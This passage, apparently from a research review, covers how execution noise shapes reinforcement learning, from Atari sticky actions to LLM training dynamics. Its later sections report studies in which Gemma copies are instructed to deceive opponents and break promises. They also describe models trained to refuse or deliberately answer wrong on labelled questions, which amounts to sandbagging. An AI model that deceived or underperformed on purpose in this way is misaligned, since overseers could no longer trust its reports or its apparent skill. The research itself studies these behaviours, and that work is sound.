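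They also prove that a policy that is optimal under such noise does at least as well when the noise decreases or stops. The guarantee doesn't extend to Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to a continuous action such as a motor's force. The policy also may not be the best one in an error-free world, as SARSA's detour shows.

The guarantee does not hold in games, because the other players' errors stop too. For example, in the Hawk-Dove population where a bird that makes a mistake always plays Dove, every bird intends Hawk at a competence of 0.4. When the errors stop, the average payoff falls from 0.68 to −1.

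Shani and colleagues tested their programs on five Atari games in which one wrong action can end an episode, and on six simulated bodies that learn to move or balance. In the Atari games, agents explored 1 per cent of the time in training and 0.1 per cent in testing. The simulated bodies had Gaussian noise only in training. The table compares the surrogate version with standard programs.

| Task | Standard, training | Surrogate, training | Standard, test | Surrogate, test |
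|---|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid | 8,602 | 11,476 | 9,049 | 12,846 |
| Breakout | 350 | 357 | 402 | 392 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,255 | 3,848 | 2,729 | 4,579 |
| Hopper | 1,864 | 2,566 | 3,099 | 3,037 |

Every program scored higher on every task when the noise decreased or stopped. In Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, the surrogate version's 38 per cent lead disappeared, so its advantage came from coping with noise, but in Half-cheetah most of the lead remained. All the programs trained with noise, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved if trained without it.

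In one maze, a goal worth 1 lay beyond a narrow passage beside a cliff, and there were tiny rewards on the near side. With 30 per cent exploration, the agent made enough errors that its best policy changed to staying on the near side and giving up on the goal.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), the agent's own choice causes the errors. On its way to some gold, the agent can drink whisky, which raises its exploration rate to 90 per cent. Q-learning's estimate of the value of drinking leaves out the effect of this extra exploration, because its update assumes that the agent will then walk straight to the gold. An algorithm like SARSA includes that effect in its estimate.

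In a variant from *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), the environment replaces 90 per cent of the agent's actions with random ones after it drinks the whisky. The update rule implies that a Q-learner will now avoid the whisky if it updates the values of the actions it chose, because it learns that those actions seldom work after drinking. If it instead updates the values of the actions that were executed, it still has no reason to avoid the whisky.

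### Sticky actions in Atari games

The original Atari test suite was deterministic, so a program could score well by memorising a sequence of joystick moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) introduced sticky actions to prevent this. At each time step, the game has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

At any moment, a slip leads to the same action whatever the agent intends, but the agent can still plan around slips. In Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid and can fall off, the agent can send a neutral command before it lands near the edge, which makes another hop in the same direction less likely.

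Machado and colleagues trained three programs for 50 million frames with and without sticky actions. One of them, the Brute, memorises whole sequences of moves. The other two, a SARSA program and DQN (a neural network trained by Q-learning), respond to the screen.

| Average score | The Brute | SARSA | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix, no noise | 6,909 | 4,173 | 3,501 |
| Asterix, sticky actions | 308 | 3,411 | 3,123 |
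| Space Invaders, no noise | 1,432 | 723 | 673 |
| Space Invaders, sticky actions | 148 | 583 | 687 |

The Brute went from first to last in both games. Noise has less effect on the ranking of programs that respond to the screen. *Dopamine* (2018) reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of DQN and its successor Rainbow but didn't change which was better.

These comparisons use separate training runs, with the same noise level in training and testing. In a 2015 experiment that Machado and colleagues reproduce, Hausknecht and Stone also tested networks under conditions that differed from their training. They evolved neural networks to play 61 Atari games, training some networks in deterministic games and others with random disturbances, and then tested both kinds under several conditions. Networks from the deterministic games did much worse under mild noise. Those evolved with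 disturbances handled noise better but scored lower than the others when there was no noise.

### Does noisy training help once the noise is gone?

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, obtained a more favourable result with errors chosen by a second network, the adversary, which they trained to pick the actions most harmful to the agent. In one version, the adversary took control from the agent 10 per cent of the time, like someone giving a robot a sudden push. In the other, it slightly altered every action.

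Tessler and colleagues then tested the agents without the adversary, using robot bodies of various weights. In most tasks, agents from both versions outperformed a standard program, even when nothing disturbed them. In a pole-balancing task, however, agents trained with sudden takeovers did worse. The researchers suggest the adversary may have been too strong for the agent to learn the task at all.

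Random noise produced no such benefit in a simpler pole-balancing task. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained agents at several noise levels and tested each at several levels, including no noise. Noise in the actions barely affected scores until it reached certain high levels, where they collapsed. Training with noisy observations ruined performance under all test conditions. Agents trained without disturbance generally did best, even in noisy tests.

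In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2024) found something similar in 60 variants of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. They altered the games' transition probabilities rather than the agent's actions, so that pieces occasionally made otherwise impossible moves. Both SARSA and Q-learning agents often scored higher in a noisy game after training without the noise than after training with it.

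If the noise-free policy did better in the noisy game than the policies learned with noise, the noise-trained agents hadn't yet found the best policy, perhaps because training lasted only 1,000 episodes. It doesn't follow that the noise-free policy was the best one for that game. The result is therefore better evidence of how noise slows learning than of which behaviour noise ultimately favours. Longer training doesn't always close the gap, however. When Glossop and colleagues doubled the training time for agents whose pole received random pushes, those agents still performed worse than the ones trained without disturbance.

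Bono and colleagues explain the effect by where the agents explored. Noise-free training did worse when the two kinds of agent had visited different situations. (The correlations they print, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, have the wrong sign for this explanation under their own definitions, which is probably a slip.)

More recent work seldom removes action noise after training. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds Gaussian noise to the actions of trained agents. This tests whether a trained policy tolerates errors, but the errors can't affect what the agent learns.

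In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) varied the noise during training on three simulated walking and running tasks. On the harder tasks, observation noise made networks lose plasticity, the ability to fit new data. Action noise reduced scores noticeably only at higher levels, and at the highest level Bordne and Biedenkapp saw signs of the same pattern. Periodically resetting the networks improved performance.

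Errors during training could have lasting effects if they reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to keep learning. After the noise stops, the network might relearn its old behaviour slowly, or not at all, even when the payoffs favour it. Bordne and Biedenkapp compare noise levels during training, so they do not test this possibility.

### Two learners and a question of trust

When several agents learn at once, each one's mistakes become part of the others' experience. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a learner's task stays fixed only while the other agents' policies do. Experiments that vary execution noise in this setting seem to be rare.

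Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding trust*, trained pairs of Q-learners on a repeated trust game. One player, the trustor, starts each round with 1 unit and can keep it or hand it to the other player, the trustee. A unit handed over triples, and the trustee either returns half of the 3 units or keeps them all. The players alternate roles and base their choices on what happened in the previous round.

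In a single round, the trustee does best by keeping everything, so the trustor should keep her unit. But with 1 per cent exploration, the learners came to trust and reciprocate, provided they updated their estimates slowly and weighted future rewards heavily. Trustors handed over the unit only if the last trustee had chosen to share.

Trust fell steadily as exploration increased, and distrust paired with betrayal became more common. Zheng and colleagues compare this to the trembling hand. Q-learning does not account for a learner's own future exploration, as in the cliff-walking task, but the partner's mistakes still change the rewards the learner receives.

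Some of the decline would occur even if the learners' intentions didn't change. A random choice between two actions is wrong half the time, and a mistaken betrayal also leads the next trustor to withhold her unit. If both players always followed the policy just described, slips would disrupt about 1.5 per cent of rounds at 1 per cent exploration and about 14 per cent at 10 per cent exploration. Only a larger decline would indicate that noise had changed the players' intentions. The shares Zheng and colleagues report don't separate the effect of slips from that of changed intentions.

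The researchers reduced exploration but never removed it. In their main runs, it fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent over the first 160,000 rounds. When they kept it at 1 per cent throughout, the learners ended up with the same mix of behaviour, only more slowly, so heavy early exploration had no lasting effect in this game.

This doesn't show whether trust would recover if heavy exploration destroyed it later. At the start, the learners had no settled behaviour to lose, and the remaining 1 per cent of exploration kept letting them try trusting again. Their learning rate also fell from a high starting value, so exploration wasn't the only thing that changed.

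Zheng and colleagues also placed 50 learners in a line, each playing with two neighbours. Trust emerged there too, and about 70 per cent of behaviour was trusting and reciprocating. However, maintaining trust required less exploration, and they used an exploration rate of 0.1 per cent.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained several agents together with noise in what they observed, rather than in their actions, and then tested them without it. The agents still completed their main task better than those trained by rival methods. But removing the noise hurt their performance on a second goal, where they did notably worse than agents that had noise in both training and testing, or in neither.

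The stag hunt simulation by Leonardos and Piliouras is still the closest test of whether a change in strategy lasts. In it, a period of exploration permanently moved two learners from stag to hare. However, the exploration was deliberate, and the simulation used equations for average learning, which leave out the chance that affects programs learning from individual rounds.

### Separating the effects of noise

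Action noise changes the payoff of each intended action, the situations the agent encounters and the data it learns from. In a game, it also changes what the other players do. Any of these could change the agent's behaviour, but only some of them involve the stability of strategies.

Exploration alone can change what an agent learns by helping it find rewards it might otherwise miss. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* includes a task with a low-reward goal and a high-reward goal. With the same payoffs, learners that never explored could settle for the low reward, while those that took some random actions were more likely to find the high one.

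Noise can also mislabel the data. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes an agent with a component that learns from records of the agent's actions. With sticky actions, the game sometimes carries out a different action from the one recorded. The paper suggests that these errors explain much of the agent's drop in performance, and that correct records would make the drop much smaller.

Tessler and colleagues came closest to separating these effects. They trained some agents to prepare for an adversary that never interfered while the agents collected data. This preparation alone produced most of the improvement when the adversary was meant to alter every action slightly. But when it was meant to take over suddenly, it also had to interfere during data collection for the agents to improve, because the interference gave them different experiences to learn from.

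Researchers could make a similar separation in games. They could train error-free learners on the averaged payoffs QRQᵀ, which include the effect of errors, and compare them with learners that make the errors. If both groups settle on the same intentions, the change in payoffs is enough to explain the result. If they don't, the difference must come from the data or from chance. They could then switch the first group to the original payoffs R, stop the second group's errors, and continue training both to see whether the learned intentions last.

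## Experiments with language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution. It has too many possible replies to list as rows of a payoff matrix, so researchers must decide what counts as its intended strategy before they can apply the theory.

Researchers can define a language model's strategy in three ways. It can be a pattern of behaviour that anyone can recognise in the replies, such as refusing a certain type of question. It can be the set of token probabilities that the training program calculates, which may differ from those used to generate the text. Or it can be a plan that the model states in words. Researchers can measure the first two from records, but the third is useful only if the model reports its plans truthfully.

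In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) found a reason to be cautious about stated plans. They told some copies of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, to deceive their opponents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. These copies broke 84 per cent of their promises to cooperate, but a classifier that read their private reasoning detected an intention to lie no better than chance. A second classifier, using the model's internal activations, perfectly separated lies from promises broken only by random noise, although it had just 25 examples of noise-broken promises.

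### Selecting one of two policies

Barzdukas and colleagues, whose theorem about tied policies is discussed in the section on training updates, also built models with recognisable strategies. They fine-tuned a small version of Gemma 3 on 1,500 sample replies to multiple-choice science questions. Each question was labelled A or B, and the same questions appeared under both labels. In half the replies, a character named Alice answered A questions correctly and refused B questions. In the other half, a character named Bob did the reverse. The resulting model replied as Alice or as Bob about equally often.

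They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on A questions only, with a reward for each correct answer and none for using either name. The model came to reply as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, close to the original model's 0.65, while its accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to 0. Training on B questions instead had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the questions it refused, so training had changed its choice of policy.

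In the idealised version of this process, the policies stay fixed and only their weights change. Let wᵢ be the weight of policy i, rᵢ its average reward on the training questions, and R̄ the average reward of the whole mixture. If the weights come from a softmax with logits ηᵢ, ordinary gradient ascent gives

η̇ᵢ = wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄),

which is the ordinary-gradient equation from the section on training updates, with whole policies in place of single actions.

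Alice's refusals don't reduce the reward in training because no B questions come up, much as the responder's threat in the ultimatum game doesn't reduce her payoff while every offer is High. A third policy that answered both kinds of question would earn the same reward as Alice on A questions and more on B questions. If the model also contained such a policy, selection would favour it over Alice once training included any B questions, however rare.

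The effect also occurred in a version without named policies, where one policy reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. The reward depended only on the final answer. Training on B questions, which the Chinese policy answered, raised the share of Chinese reasoning on A questions from 40 to 95 per cent, and accuracy on A questions fell from 55 to 11 per cent.

Barzdukas and colleagues also used years as labels. In the fine-tuning data, 80 per cent of replies followed a policy of refusing questions dated after 2024, 15 per cent followed one of refusing those after 2025, and 5 per cent followed one of refusing those after 2026. A round of training on 2025 questions raised the second policy's share to 81 per cent, and a further round on 2026 questions raised the third's to 96 per cent. A rare policy can therefore become dominant when the rewards change, provided the model still gives it some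 probability.

### How temperature changes executed play

Alice's weight roughly doubled in the first experiment, but accuracy on A questions rose by only about half. Barzdukas and colleagues trace the difference to the temperature setting. At temperature 1 the model samples tokens according to its calculated probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token.

Accuracy was measured at temperature 0, which magnifies small imbalances. If the model gives Alice a probability of 55 per cent on a question, it replies as Alice every time. In preliminary runs of the same test at temperature 1, accuracy doubled as expected, from 0.30 to 0.60.

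Temperature therefore changes executed play without changing the calculated probabilities, but no incompetence matrix can represent this effect. With a matrix Q, a small change in intentions always produces a small change in behaviour, whereas at temperature 0 a shift in Alice's probability from 49 to 51 per cent changes the reply completely. So a policy with a weight of 40 per cent could be invisible in tests at temperature 0 and still be common enough for later training to revive it.

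### A better but clumsier policy

Neither Alice nor Bob made execution errors. The selection equation suggests what would happen if one policy did, but this is an inference, not an experimental result.

Suppose a model can use either of two policies to solve programming tasks, and earns a reward of 1 for each task solved and 0 otherwise. The ambitious policy solves 90 per cent of tasks when the model executes it correctly, but slips ruin 40 per cent of attempts. The plain policy solves 70 per cent when executed correctly, and slips ruin only 5 per cent of attempts. Their average rewards are 0.54 and 0.665, so training favours the plain policy, even though the ambitious one would solve more tasks if the model made no slips.

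In the idealised equation, the ambitious policy falls from an equal share to 1 per cent after about 430 units of time. The change is fully reversible: if all slips then stop, the policy earns 0.2 more than its rival and returns to an equal share after about 270 units.

A real training run samples a limited number of replies. Barzdukas and colleagues sampled 256 per step for 500 steps, or 128,000 in all. If the weight of the ambitious policy had fallen to one in a million, a run of that size would most likely never sample a reply from that policy, so training could not reward it.

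The equation also assumes that the policies stay the same, but practice might make the ambitious one less error-prone. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) separate this improvement from selection between policies in *Select and Improve*. They taught a small model arithmetic on eleven scrambled symbols. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Working forwards through the operations suits the first type, and working backwards suits the second.

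The models were fine-tuned on problems with two to five operations, using one strategy or both, and then trained with reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on problems with six to nine operations.

| Strategies in the fine-tuning data | Before reinforcement learning | After training on short problems | After training on long problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
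| Forward only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both, chosen at random | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

The model that could use both strategies learned to match each problem to the right strategy within about 40 training steps, and its execution of the strategies kept improving well after that. Training on short problems improved this matching but not the execution.

If selection is usually faster than improvement, an error-prone policy could lose most of its weight before practice makes it reliable. It would be more likely to survive if it were the only policy that worked at all on some problems, since training could then keep it for those problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which training settled on a single output format that was not necessarily the best.

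### When training leaves only one strategy

Whether behaviour can recover after errors stop depends on how much variety training has preserved. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) studied language models whose accuracy suddenly collapsed late in training. This happened in two model families and with five training recipes, including GRPO, a common method that samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

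Huang and colleagues define two replies as belonging to the same strategy if, in training, reinforcing one also makes the other more likely and both respond similarly to updates from all the other replies. In a test on maths problems, replies that used the same solution method mostly reinforced one another. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions on the size of the training steps and the length of replies, GRPO and two related methods will probably concentrate almost all the probability for a given question on one strategy.

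This is compatible with Krishnamurthy and colleagues' result, because the model can keep different strategies for different questions. Huang and colleagues argue that collapse occurs when the model as a whole has too few usable strategies left to maintain its accuracy. They also prove that a common safeguard, penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point, fails if the reward gap between the best strategy and the next best is large enough relative to the penalty.

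One proposed index warns of collapse by measuring how similar the updates from different replies are. For eight replies, it equals 1 if the updates are unrelated and 8 if they are identical, and a value above 1.013 triggers the warning. An accompanying training method prompts the model with several solution methods and keeps any one of them from getting too far ahead of the others. It improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points over other training methods.

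*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how variety disappears at the level of single tokens, measuring variety by the entropy H of the token probabilities. In the simplest case it considers, raising a token's logit reduces H if the token's probability is above e^(−H) and increases H if it is below. With two tokens at 90 and 10 per cent, the threshold is about 72 per cent, so rewarding the common token lowers H and rewarding the rare one raises it. Once errors have made one strategy dominant, further rewards for it therefore make the alternatives even rarer.

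### When the sampling and training programs disagree

Language model training already involves an unintended form of execution error. For speed, engineers generally use one program, the inference engine, to generate replies and another, the training engine, to calculate updates. Both load the same model, but they round numbers differently and add them in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The training engine's probabilities correspond to the intended mix x, and the inference engine's to the executed mix y.

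Yao, Liu and colleagues (August 2025) described the problem and proposed importance sampling, which multiplies each token's update by the ratio of the token's probability in the training engine to its probability in the inference engine. The same ratio, xⱼ/yⱼ, corrects a Cross learner that credits executed actions.

The two engines assign almost the same probability to most tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports a small average difference for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but the two probabilities differed by a factor of about 2.7 for a few tokens. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks the model uses, and *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and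 Inference Routers* (2025) identifies this as the main source of instability in reinforcement learning for these models.

To measure the effect of the mismatch alone, the zero-mismatch study introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. A mixture-of-experts model trained on maths problems with a standard inference engine improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a separate test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a test score of 0.534.

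The smaller model, trained with GRPO, kept a reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With the standard engine, its reward fell to about 0.4 in one version and almost to zero in another. The two versions differed in which engine's probabilities they used to measure how far the policy had moved.

The collapses seem to come from faulty updates. In the first ten steps of another run, updates moved the probabilities of 17.3 per cent of tokens in the wrong direction, making rewarded tokens less likely or penalised ones more likely. With VeXact, every token's probability moved in the right direction. The collapses show that small execution errors can ruin training by distorting what the model learns from each reply. They aren't evidence that errors had made a different strategy stable, because the average mismatch is probably too small to change which strategy earns the most. The study compares separate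 runs, so we can't tell from it whether a collapsed model would recover if the mismatch disappeared.

Correcting the mismatch is harder than the simple ratio suggests. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, express the disagreement between the engines as the factor d by which the odds of a token differ. If the training engine gives the token probability p, the ratio of the two probabilities is

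p + (1 − p)d.

With d = 2, the ratio is 1.5 for a token with a probability of 50 per cent, but only 1.01 for one with a probability of 99 per cent.

Multiplying by the exact ratio removes the bias from each token's update, but on rare tokens the ratio can be so large that a single token dominates the step. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues' upper limit on the error was more than twenty times as high with the exact correction as with no correction. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* therefore uses truncated importance sampling, which caps the ratio.

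A fixed cap mainly affects tokens that the model was unsure about, because the ratio varies most for them. Yu and colleagues found that d hardly depends on p, so they use a cap of 1 + t(1 − p), where t is a fixed threshold. This cap treats equally large disagreements alike, and it gave the best average score on five maths benchmarks for all three models they tested.

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, a fixed cap plus a rule that discards replies with too much total mismatch nearly matched VeXact's results. Other methods reduce the mismatch itself. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) uses a more precise number format, and another approach makes the training engine reuse the inference engine's choice of sub-networks. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) warns that reusing those choices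 may introduce its own bias.

These errors normally continue after training ends, because people usually run the finished model on an inference engine too. Capped ratios correct the updates but don't remove the difference between the two engines.

### A prisoner's dilemma with random slips

Tirapongprasert and colleagues had copies of Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the classic payoffs. To add execution errors, a program reversed each chosen action with a probability of 10 per cent. In the instructions, the researchers told the copies that either player might occasionally take an unintended action. They also assigned each copy one of three characters: neutral players were to maximise their own payoff, benevolent players were to avoid deceiving or exploiting others, and deceptive players were to mislead others.

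In some games the players could send each other a short message every round. Without messages, neutral players behaved like unforgiving versions of tit-for-tat. In one game, a player defected deliberately in round 6 to test its opponent. The two then retaliated out of step, and from about round 20 both always defected. After both had defected, neutral players returned to cooperation 22 per cent of the time with messages and 9 per cent without.

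Tirapongprasert and colleagues then put the average payoffs per round into the replicator equation. They report the following values, which seem to come from the games with messages.

| Payoff to | against neutral | against deceptive | against benevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent players earn the most against every type, so they take over the population. Against neutral players, however, they earn only 0.01 more than the next-best type, and when the researchers resampled the games, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of samples. Without messages, an all-neutral population was stable in 86 per cent of samples and an all-deceptive one in 26 per cent.

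If two players always intended to cooperate, the random reversals alone would lower their average payoff from 3 to 2.89. Two neutral players earned only 2.33, so most of the shortfall from 3 came from defections they chose. They may have chosen some of those in response to slips, but finding out how many would require a comparison with error-free games.

This study used instructions, not training, to give the models their characters, and it modelled evolution with an equation. The results therefore indicate which character selection would favour at one error rate, but not whether errors changed which character won or what a model would learn from playing games with errors.

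### Poor execution that isn't accidental

Tirapongprasert and colleagues count it as a lie when a player defects on purpose and then claims it was a mistake. They can detect these lies because their program records both the action the player chose and the action that was carried out. Outside such a game, an observer may see only that the model did badly.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a model whose wrong answers followed a rule and weren't slips. In this version of the Alice and Bob experiment, the characters answered the questions they had previously refused with the letter after the correct one, such as D when the answer was C. The model has to work out the right answer to follow this rule. After training on A questions, its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.65 on A questions and fell from 0.40 to 0.15 on B questions.

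The questions were the same under both labels, so these failures should have been about equally common under each if they were ordinary slips. The experiment means that researchers can't assume a model's poor execution is accidental. It doesn't show that models fail on purpose without being trained to, because the fine-tuning data taught this model to do so.

Estimating an incompetence matrix from the B questions alone would underestimate the model's skill. More practice might reduce genuine slips, but practice on A questions made the wrong answers on B questions more common. Detecting this pattern requires comparing questions that differ only in their label.

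### An experiment that could settle the question

Researchers would need complete control over execution errors to find out whether the errors change what a language model learns, and whether the change lasts. They could start with a model like Barzdukas and colleagues', which has two recognisable policies, and let it play a game against copies of itself. A separate program would replace some of the chosen actions according to a known matrix Q(λ). The model could not make these errors deliberately, and researchers would have records of both intended and executed play.

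The stag hunt with payoffs of 4 and 3 would suit this purpose, whereas the reversal in the Hawk-Dove game would take thousands of time units. If the model starts out intending to hunt stag 85 per cent of the time, and errors are equally likely for both intentions, the equations predict that copies trained at λ = 1 and λ = 0.8 will learn to hunt stag and those trained at λ = 0.6 and λ = 0.4 will learn to hunt hare.

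The researchers would then remove the errors and continue training. At λ = 0.6 under ordinary gradient ascent, the intended share of stag should fall below 75 per cent, the dividing line without errors, after about 14 units of time. Copies should return to stag if their errors stop before that point and continue towards hare if their errors stop later. A second set of runs could use errors that depend on the intended action.

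Several details could spoil the result:

- The actions should have neutral names, since the model has probably read about the stag hunt.
- Tests should use temperature 1, because temperature 0 could make a model with 85 per cent stag look as if it always hunted stag.
- The inference and training engines should match, so that the planned errors are the only ones.
- The trainer should credit the action the model chose, and should not penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Such a penalty could keep pulling it back towards stag and make a lasting change look temporary.

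The simple equations would be a poor guide to how language models learn if copies trained at every λ ended up hunting stag, or if copies that had crossed the line returned to it.

None of the language-model studies described above ran this experiment, although another group may have. Barzdukas and colleagues trained models with recognisable policies but added no execution errors, while Tirapongprasert and colleagues added errors at a known rate without doing any training. The VeXact experiments compared training with and without a mismatch, but the mismatch came from the software and followed no known matrix.
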